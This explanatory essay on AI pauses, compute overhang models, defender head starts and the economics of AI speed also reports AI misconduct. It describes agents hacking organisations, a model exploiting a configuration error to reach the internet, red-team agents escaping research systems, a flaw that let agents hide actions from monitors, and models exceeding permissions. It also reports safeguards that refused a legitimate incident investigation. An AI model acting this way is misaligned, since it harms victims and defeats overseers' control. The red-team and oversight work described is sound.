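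According to Anthropic, the US government also issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A suspension like this keeps the models from attackers and gives defenders more time, but defenders lose access too and have to use other tools while it lasts.

OpenAI separated its users by level of access more than by date. It declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber on September 1 and began releasing it two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. According to OpenAI, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. The company plans to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak. This gives defenders hardly any head start in time, but they have an advantage in capability for as long as the refusals work and no substitute is available.

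### Gold Eagle

If many organisations search the same software with similar models, they will report the same flaws many times. The US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle partly to deal with this. President Trump ordered it on June 2, and the White House launched it on July 14. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it with companies that volunteer. It is meant to collect findings from government and industry, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs. But it can't force companies to fix anything, and at the launch the administration hadn't decided which agency would run it day to day, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted.

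The software followed in August. It takes in reports, checks whether they are valid, removes duplicates and opens a case in CISA's existing disclosure system for those that qualify, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). This should help with sorting, which takes up much of the maintainers' time, but it doesn't provide anyone to write patches. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

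There don't seem to be any published figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix. In late October, more than three months after the launch, CISA's Jay Gazlay said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. He also doubted that the number of unpatched flaws is the right thing to worry about, telling a conference that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," as MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports. A flaw in an internal system matters much less than one that lets a stranger run code on a machine connected to the internet. Gazlay wants agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to use.

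If he's right, and if maintainers patched the most dangerous flaws first, Glasswing has provided more protection than its 12 percent figure suggests. Maintainers certainly patched some of the most dangerous flaws. For example, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine by exploiting a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and that flaw now has a patch. But no published figure shows how much of the total danger came from the patched flaws.

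Gazlay also pointed out that attackers still mostly get in by familiar methods. Organisations can use a head start to defend against these methods without waiting for a patch, for example by tightening identity checks, dividing up their networks and monitoring outgoing data. Anthropic likewise recommends multi-factor authentication and thorough logging because they work even when a patch arrives late.

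### When the safeguards stop the defenders

Restrictions can also hinder defenders when they urgently need help. In July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate the break-in. The records contained attack code and commands, and the safeguards apparently couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one.

The incident shows that an open-weight model can be a useful fallback, but not that releasing the strongest models openly would make the world safer. Hugging Face was able to read its records with GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the frontier.

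Developers may also be able to fix the problem without releasing any weights. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards for security professionals who can show that their work is legitimate. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving more defenders the model's capabilities while keeping the model from people who might misuse it. Such schemes help in an emergency only if the defender has already been approved, so hospitals and small companies would have to apply in advance.

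### Why biology needs a longer head start

Software defenders have two advantages that biological defenders lack. They can use the same model as an attacker to look for the flaws the attacker would find, and they can send fixes to millions of machines over the internet. Vaccine developers with access to a model that can help someone make a virus still wouldn't know which virus an attacker will choose, and their vaccines have to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people in clinics.

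The COVID-19 vaccines give an idea of how long this takes. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. On December 2, 326 days later, British regulators authorised the first vaccine backed by results from a large trial. That was exceptionally fast, and getting doses to most of the world took much longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days, which would still be over a month longer than the nine weeks between the start of Glasswing and Fable 5.

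For software, the count can start when defenders get the model, but for a vaccine against an unknown virus, it starts when someone identifies the virus, perhaps after people have begun to fall ill. Defenders therefore can't finish the vaccine during a head start, but governments can use the time to build factories and prepare trials, which speeds up later work.

Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, don't depend on knowing which virus to expect. One company can introduce screening fairly quickly, but an attacker only needs to find a supplier that doesn't screen. A stockpile takes money, manufacturing and storage. None of this requires early access to a dangerous model, so a defender-first window helps biological defence less than an early, credible warning would.

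## Does pausing development remove danger or only move it?

A company that holds back a finished model can keep training the next one. If it pauses development instead, the stronger model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it and it can't escape. But the pause has to end eventually, and much of what goes into a model keeps building up in the meantime. The danger may then grow faster than it would have without the pause.

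### What piles up during a pause

Developers build better models with more chips, more data and better ideas. A pause in training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. When the pause ends, developers can use what has accumulated, so they progress faster than before. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. If the overhang is large, a one-year pause delays the next dangerous capability by much less than a year. The pause can also bunch capabilities together, so that ones that would have come a year apart arrive within a few months of one another.

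A participant in an online debate about AI progress guessed that making AI a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of engineers all take time, however impressive the models are. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause today would delay later milestones by only about six months. The world would spend an extra year at today's level of capability but six months less in the period just before those milestones.

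That may be a poor trade, because safety researchers can probably do more useful work when they can study models close to the dangerous ones. If they get twice as much done per month in the later period, the year gained and the half-year lost cancel out. The commenter still thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance. Others replied that the estimate only holds if AI research follows the same path either way. They believed the field turned to large general-purpose language models because of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and might otherwise have chosen something safer. If they're right, holding back an idea can change what people build as well as when they build it.

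Evidence from other technologies gives the overhang argument less support. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked at whether progress in AI and other fields slowed after past large leaps, as it should if a leap uses up potential that would otherwise have driven later progress. The group found no sign of a slowdown. If AI behaves the same way, a pause would delay later milestones by close to its full length. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and the group studied leaps rather than pauses.

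In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people worried about AI have dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She points out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued genetic modification of humans, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. Ideas can also lie unused for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

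Grace includes the overhang argument in her list of objections to slowing down. She suspects that people often treat any nonzero force as overwhelming, and so assume that a delay is worthless if nobody can stop AI forever. This seems a fair reply to the cruder versions of the argument, since an overhang that cancels half of a delay still leaves the other half. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but they are less helpful on whether a delay reduces the danger, because few of them involve anything that grows as fast as the computing power available for AI.

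### How much of a lost year comes back

Gan works out what growing compute does to a delay. In Gan's model, a laboratory's compute quadruples every year, and it normally spends half on capability research, which makes its models more capable. Suppose it starts with 100 units of compute and spends 50 on this research. After a year's wait it has 400 units, of which 50 is only one eighth. It can therefore follow its original path exactly, reaching every milestone a year late, with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Gan calls this the replay identity:

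x × exp(−G × d) × K(d + u) = x × K(u)

Here K is the laboratory's total compute at a given time, G is its growth rate, x is the usual research share, d is the length of the wait, and u is the time since development began. The left side is the research compute of a laboratory that starts late, and the right side is the research compute of one that starts on time.

The replay leaves three eighths of the laboratory's compute free for other uses. The laboratory could spend it on safety research or on serving customers, or it could sprint to make up for lost time. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. At full speed, the sprint to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan's equations then give these results for a laboratory that first does no capability research for 12 months:

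| Share of compute for capability research after the pause | Development takes | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (replay) | 18 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 50% (the usual share) | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 100% | 8.6 months | 2.6 months |

A laboratory that simply returns to its old habits makes up almost seven of the 12 months it lost. This is close to the guess from the online debate, though the reasoning is different.

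The choice also affects how much safety research the laboratory does before the final milestone. If it keeps up its ordinary safety research throughout, the replay adds 12 months of that work, while going back to the usual share adds only about five. On Gan's figures, 12 extra months would cut the hazard at that stage to about 36 percent of its original level, and five would cut it to about 64 percent. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on the rules in force when it ends. If a government only sets a restart date, the laboratory is free to sprint. Also limiting the share of compute for capability research, or the monthly risk, can preserve more of the delay.

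These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan fitted the benefit of safety research to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured it. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the laboratory does. Investors might buy fewer chips if a long pause meant fewer new products, which would shrink the overhang. But a laboratory that kept running small experiments during a pause would end it with better methods as well as more chips, and could catch up faster than the table shows.

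### When only one developer pauses

Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability in March and its closest rival would reach it in May. If the leading company pauses for a year, the capability arrives in May instead of March, and the company ends up ten months behind its rival. If the second-place company pauses, the capability still arrives in March. Either pause does remove one possible source of harm, the model that the company would have trained. That helps with loss of control, because every developer adds some danger of its own, but it helps much less with misuse, because an attacker needs only one supplier.

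Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It can burn a lead, slowing down only as long as it stays ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A company that drops out can still put its staff and chips into safety research and share the results, but its rivals go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

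According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay applied to the model's release, so it didn't prevent Anthropic from developing the next one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models why companies don't slow down by themselves. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When they race, development takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with 75 percent probability. When a common rule sets the same research share for all three, chosen to serve their joint interests, development takes 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 percent.

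Because compute keeps growing, such a slowdown would require very deep cuts to capability research. Reducing the share of compute spent on that research from 50 to 25 percent delays the final milestone only from month 18 to month 22. Gan's formula implies that to stretch development to 69 months, each laboratory would have to reduce that share to about 0.06 percent, which is close to a full stop.

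If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under the common rule. Audits don't solve this problem either. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall only to 53.6 percent.

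Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every laboratory published its findings at once, since nobody could get ahead. But the only danger in the model is loss of control. If the findings included a dangerous capability, publishing them would give it to attackers too, and Gan acknowledges that they would also reach foreign rivals. The size of all these effects depends on how much each laboratory wants to win. Gan chose that value to make the three laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model doesn't prove that real companies race for this reason.

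### Pausing together

Developers could avoid falling behind by pausing at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that they test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers then hear about the discovery and pause related work. They all resume only after analysing the capability, putting precautions in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest of four versions, taking part is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. Such a scheme works only if testers find the capability in time.

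Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely, though he wants them to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that those states don't join. He asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's other two reasons would also apply to such a pause, so the disagreement is partly about whether safety can keep up without one.

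Carlsmith thinks the incentives for a joint slowdown may be better than people assume. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have good reason to rush too. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. The best choice depends on what each country expects of the other, as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

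Countries would therefore need a way to check on each other, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that this gets harder the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind another. If only the leader stopped, the other country would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer left to learn as the gap closes. During an agreed pause, both countries keep adding chips for safety research and for customers. After two years, the country that is behind could secretly restart and use its larger supply of chips to close the same gap in 5.7 months, leaving its rival much less time to notice and respond.

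The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring each country needs to deter cheating. In the example, the monitoring eventually costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement:

| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
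| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |

The AI Futures Project has proposed an American–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, which would have to last much longer than any of these. Gan's exact figures in months mean little, because they rest on assumptions about what each country wants and what monitoring costs. But as long as compute keeps growing, it seems right that an overhang makes a pause easier to break, as well as speeding up development afterward. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would slow the overhang's growth.

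Restraint by one country can even increase the danger to the world. In the same model, some domestic rules lower the leading country's own risk but raise the global risk if the country behind keeps racing. These rules slow the leading country most near the end of development, when the other country can catch up at a high level of capability.

Carlsmith still thinks it's important to be able to slow down. Safety research takes time, and if humanity can't restrain AI development, it has no plan for a situation where its survival depends on restraint. He calls preparing to slow down "building the brakes". Advanced AI needs many specialised chips from a narrow supply chain, which governments could control. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic rules than international ones, because a single government can already regulate all the companies in its country.

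Carlsmith also takes the costs of a slowdown seriously, including the delay to AI's benefits. Effective international controls could concentrate power over AI in very few hands, and a country that restrains itself unwisely may fall behind an authoritarian one. Badly designed rules could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He accepts that an overhang could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the accumulated progress. A pause that also stopped safety research would waste much of the time it was meant to provide, but allowing that research while banning other AI development is difficult.

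The case for building the ability to pause AI development is stronger than the case for any particular pause, because people can build it now and decide whether to use it later, when they know more about the danger. But this ability has a drawback even if it is never used, because an institution that could stop AI development worldwide would have a great deal of power from the day it was founded.

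### The pauses of 2026

According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic sorta calls for pause on AI development*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in early 2023 asking all frontier laboratories to pause developing powerful new models for six months, but the laboratories carried on. The pauses of 2026 were shorter and covered less than the letter had proposed, and most followed incidents in which models had attacked real organisations or got past controls.

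On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then began a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever works. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the pause evidently delayed that model only briefly, if at all. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much the hold delayed later models.

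In a similar case, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic announced on July 30, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause applied to the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic also halted cyber tests by outside evaluators. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, about three weeks after disclosing the pause. Nobody outside the company knows whether the pause delayed that release.

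OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and also stopped using them internally. This briefly reduced both the state hazard from existing models and the step hazard of training stronger ones. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

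There is more evidence of what this pause achieved than of what either summer pause achieved. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. They found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems, and that updated versions of Brotli have since been released. The eleven-day pause therefore led to at least one repair that protects people outside OpenAI.

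Other weaknesses may remain. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

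OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. KTVU dates the decision to September 28 and attributes it to concerns among the company's researchers. Shelving the model protected the public from that version but didn't stop OpenAI from developing another. By December, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over AISI's Zero Energy network.

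### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, though no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, which means making the model behave as its developer intends. If he isn't satisfied in January, the company will wait longer.

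UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause and that Amodei expects it to make up part of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that six weeks without pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate supports its case, and he concedes that his is probably slightly too low. Still, the result is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods for those six weeks and then use them in the delayed run.

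The same announcement included a rule that may have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a METR study which found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Delaying the use of each new model therefore slows work on its successors, and the delays add up over several generations. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that this would postpone automation of AI research by about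 two months and of office work by three and a half to five, but he considers all these estimates very uncertain.

A delay of two or three days can still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks well. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. If these measures make its weights harder to steal, sophisticated attackers will have to wait longer for a substitute, even though the next model arrives on almost the same date. Anthropic could perhaps have done some of this work without a pause, so not all of the benefit comes from it.

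Outsiders can't easily check how long the pause is. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors on October 26, before its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, but it doesn't think Anthropic lost many sales by waiting. The company is withholding some newer models from general release until it has better safeguards against misuse, but it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement.

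## Is it safer to spread dangerous capabilities out or to pass through them quickly?

Most proposals for a pause assume that approaching dangerous AI more slowly is safer, as long as rivals don't undermine the pause. Some economists argue that slowing down can be more dangerous. A society that already has dangerous technology faces a risk every year until the danger passes, so it may be safer to get through that period quickly. People who want to slow down reply that hurrying creates new problems before anyone has solved the old ones.

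### The case for hurrying

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument about technology in general. It concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Let δ(A) be the hazard rate at technology level A, and v(A) the speed at which technology moves through that level. A small step dA then takes dA/v(A) years, so the cumulative hazard is

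H = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

Doubling the speed of progress everywhere halves the cumulative hazard, H. If a dangerous stretch of progress carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, the risk is about 18 percent if it lasts 20 years and just under 10 percent if it lasts 10. People on the faster path spend less time at each dangerous level, though the path may look worse to them because riskier technology arrives sooner.

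Speed only helps if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress only changes when it happens. In this model, standing still forever also makes a catastrophe certain, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

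In the paper's model, the hazard eventually falls because progress makes people richer. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it lets people consume more. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern the paper calls an existential risk Kuznets curve. In a numerical example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology, at a time when the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

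AI may also provide protection directly. Models that patch software flaws as fast as other models find them would remove much of the danger from cyberattacks, but delaying AI would delay these models too.

### Where speed stops helping

The simple result assumes that faster progress brings forward everything that affects the hazard, including protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with the square of time, no matter how fast technology grows. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, H is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Laws, hospital equipment and international trust may well keep their own pace like this while AI speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that supporting vaccines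 while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

Speed may also add danger of its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on a given stretch but multiplies the hazard rate by 2 to the power ζ, with these results if safety policy stays the same:

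| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Time | H for the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state hazard) | unchanged | halved | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | halved | 0.7 times |
| 1 (step hazard) | doubled | halved | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | halved | doubled |

A value above 1 means that two risky advances are more dangerous together than one after the other, perhaps because the same few people have to check both.

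In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage explaining that this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress. Suppose that at the current speed a stretch of progress carries a state hazard of 0.08 and a speed-related hazard of 0.02, with ζ equal to 2:

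| Speed | State hazard | Speed-related hazard | Total H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the current speed | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Current speed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Twice the current speed | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Four times the current speed | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In this example the safest choice is to go twice as fast, but swapping the two starting figures makes it half as fast. A safest speed above zero rules out stopping forever, but it doesn't show whether AI is now moving slower or faster than that speed, and nobody has measured this. 2PM therefore goes too far in taking the paper as support for its view that leaders should outrun risk instead of waiting.

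The Kuznets curve also depends on governments weighing safety against consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments already spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They do not oppose regulating dangerous technology, and in their model speed helps largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

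If nobody does anything to reduce the danger, faster growth can make it worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by very powerful AI in which the extinction hazard rises with consumption, and therefore with growth. In this model, a strongly risk-averse planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grows. The Faster, Please! commentary *AI acceleration*, which favours speed, mentions a similar finding by the economist Chad Jones. He concludes that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, though people might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer.

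### When problems arrive faster than answers

One argument for spreading capabilities out is that they might otherwise arrive very fast. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed AI that could do all the work of AI researchers. He thought there was a real possibility that it would make software progress ten times as fast. Developers would then get ten years of improvement in training methods in one year, enough to train an equally capable model with a ten-thousandth of the compute. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in a year, but starting with AI that already matched the best human researchers.

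Davidson uses a toy example to show how progress could keep speeding up even as ideas get harder to find. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the findings make it possible to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. His evidence, from image recognition, fell close to the boundary between these cases. He thought the best reason to doubt a tenfold acceleration was that experiments are slow and expensive. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is far short of tenfold.

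Davidson worried that this burst might come just as new dangerous capabilities were emerging and older methods of controlling models were failing. Judging by companies' declarations, dangerous capabilities have so far arrived months apart, but ten years of progress in one year would make those gaps much shorter.

Suppose four dangerous capabilities appear, and a single team needs six months to build a defence against each. If they arrive six months apart, the team finishes each defence just as the next capability appears. Each capability goes without a defence for six months, or 24 capability-months in all. If they arrive three months apart, the team falls behind, and the capabilities go without a defence for 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, or 42 in all. If they arrive together, the gaps are 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, or 60 in all.

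If each unprotected capability adds 0.5 percent a month to the hazard, the risk of catastrophe is 11 percent in the first case, 19 in the second and 26 in the third. The team finishes at month 24 in all three cases, so bunching the capabilities raises the risk without ending the danger any sooner.

For n capabilities arriving s months apart, each needing r months of work, the total exposure is

E = n × r + (r − s) × n(n − 1)/2

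as long as s is no greater than r. The second term is the backlog, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of capabilities. With eight capabilities three months apart, the exposure is 132 capability-months, more than three times the figure for four. Once the gaps are as long as the response, spacing the capabilities further apart no longer reduces their exposure.

The result depends on the assumption that one team does the work one piece at a time. Here are the totals, in capability-months, under some other assumptions:

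| Arrival of the four capabilities | One team | Four teams in parallel | One defence covers all four | One team, then a protective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months apart | 24 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 months apart | 42 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| 1 month apart | 54 | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| All at once | 60 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

With four teams, bunching the arrivals no longer raises the total. A single defence that covers every capability also lowers the total for simultaneous arrival to 24, the same as for one team with well-spaced arrivals. But spacing still helps when there is a single defence, because the later capabilities appear after it is ready.

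In the last column, the fifth arrival is an AI that protects against all four dangers, and it comes after the same interval as the others. This column illustrates the argument for speed, which is that reaching the protective AI sooner can do more good than working through the backlog. The argument assumes that the protection works on the day it arrives. If installing it took six months, the total for simultaneous arrival would rise back to 24, no better than wide spacing. The slow patching in Project Glasswing suggests that such a delay is likely.

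The quickest way to reduce exposure may be to improve the response. With capabilities three months apart, doubling the gap cuts exposure from 42 to 24, while instead halving the time the team needs to respond cuts it to 12 without delaying any useful technology.

### A short interval isn't necessarily a widening gap

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the same comparison in general terms:

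τ_capability < τ_response

The left side of the inequality is the usual interval between important changes to the AI systems in use, and the right side is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the inequality doesn't imply that control is slipping.

A company that releases a new model every two months can still keep up if a full safety response takes six months. Existing restrictions may already cover most of the new models, some changes are too small to need a new response, and the company can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Releasing this often becomes a problem when the company repeatedly deploys important changes before anyone has assessed or contained them.

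The paper defines the gap between capability and control as

G = C_AI − C_control

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and C_control for people's ability to monitor, limit and interrupt them. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the formula can't produce a number. Even with such a scale, a growing gap might still be within a safe margin, while a steady one might already be too wide. A single score could also hide a serious weakness, because better safeguards in biology don't make up for missing ones in cybersecurity. It therefore seems more useful to ask of each new capability whether an existing defence covers it than to compare the average speeds of AI and regulation.

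### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

If nobody knows the safest speed, a regulator might set a provisional one and change it as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this idea in *Technology Speed Limits*, using a model in which a company expands a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People can learn which it is by using more of the technology, or by waiting for its effects to show. Using more is risky because the expansion is irreversible, but waiting delays the benefits.

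The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains disproportionately if the technology succeeds or bears too little of the harm if it fails. The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit: in each period, the regulator caps how far the company may expand the technology, based on what people have learned so far. Below the cap, the company decides for itself and pays no penalty.

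Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had chosen the path using its own information, whatever the company knows privately and however much it likes risk. The limit stops the company from going faster, and a company that likes risk more than society does will go slower than the limit only if it has a good reason, such as worrying evidence that the regulator hasn't seen. Its caution then benefits society too.

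They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. That matters because companies may otherwise push ahead, expecting the regulator to give in.

The proof still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, even when harm is harder to fix at a larger scale. But the model has one company and no foreign rival, and it assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced. The proof supports tying the pace to evidence instead of to a fixed restart date. It doesn't favour slowness, because encouraging evidence could justify a high limit.

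### Taking until 2040

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 would stretch the transition over more than a decade. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that its writers offer as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, gave its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

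- Governments buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself, while ordinary research continues.
- Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that the exception is the model weights.
- Other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI.
- If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

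The last principle is meant to deal with the overhang. Kokotajlo expects that if countries started racing again after a long slowdown, they would have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Destroying the new data centres would return them roughly to where they started, but it's hard to imagine governments doing this willingly just as their agreement breaks down.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months won't be enough to make superintelligence safe. A capable model might hide its faults until nobody can correct them, so developers can't count on finding and fixing each problem as they go. They may also have to stop several times and repeat a training run with a different design. He isn't sure that human researchers could finish this work in ten years, but thinks trustworthy AI researchers might help them finish it in a few.

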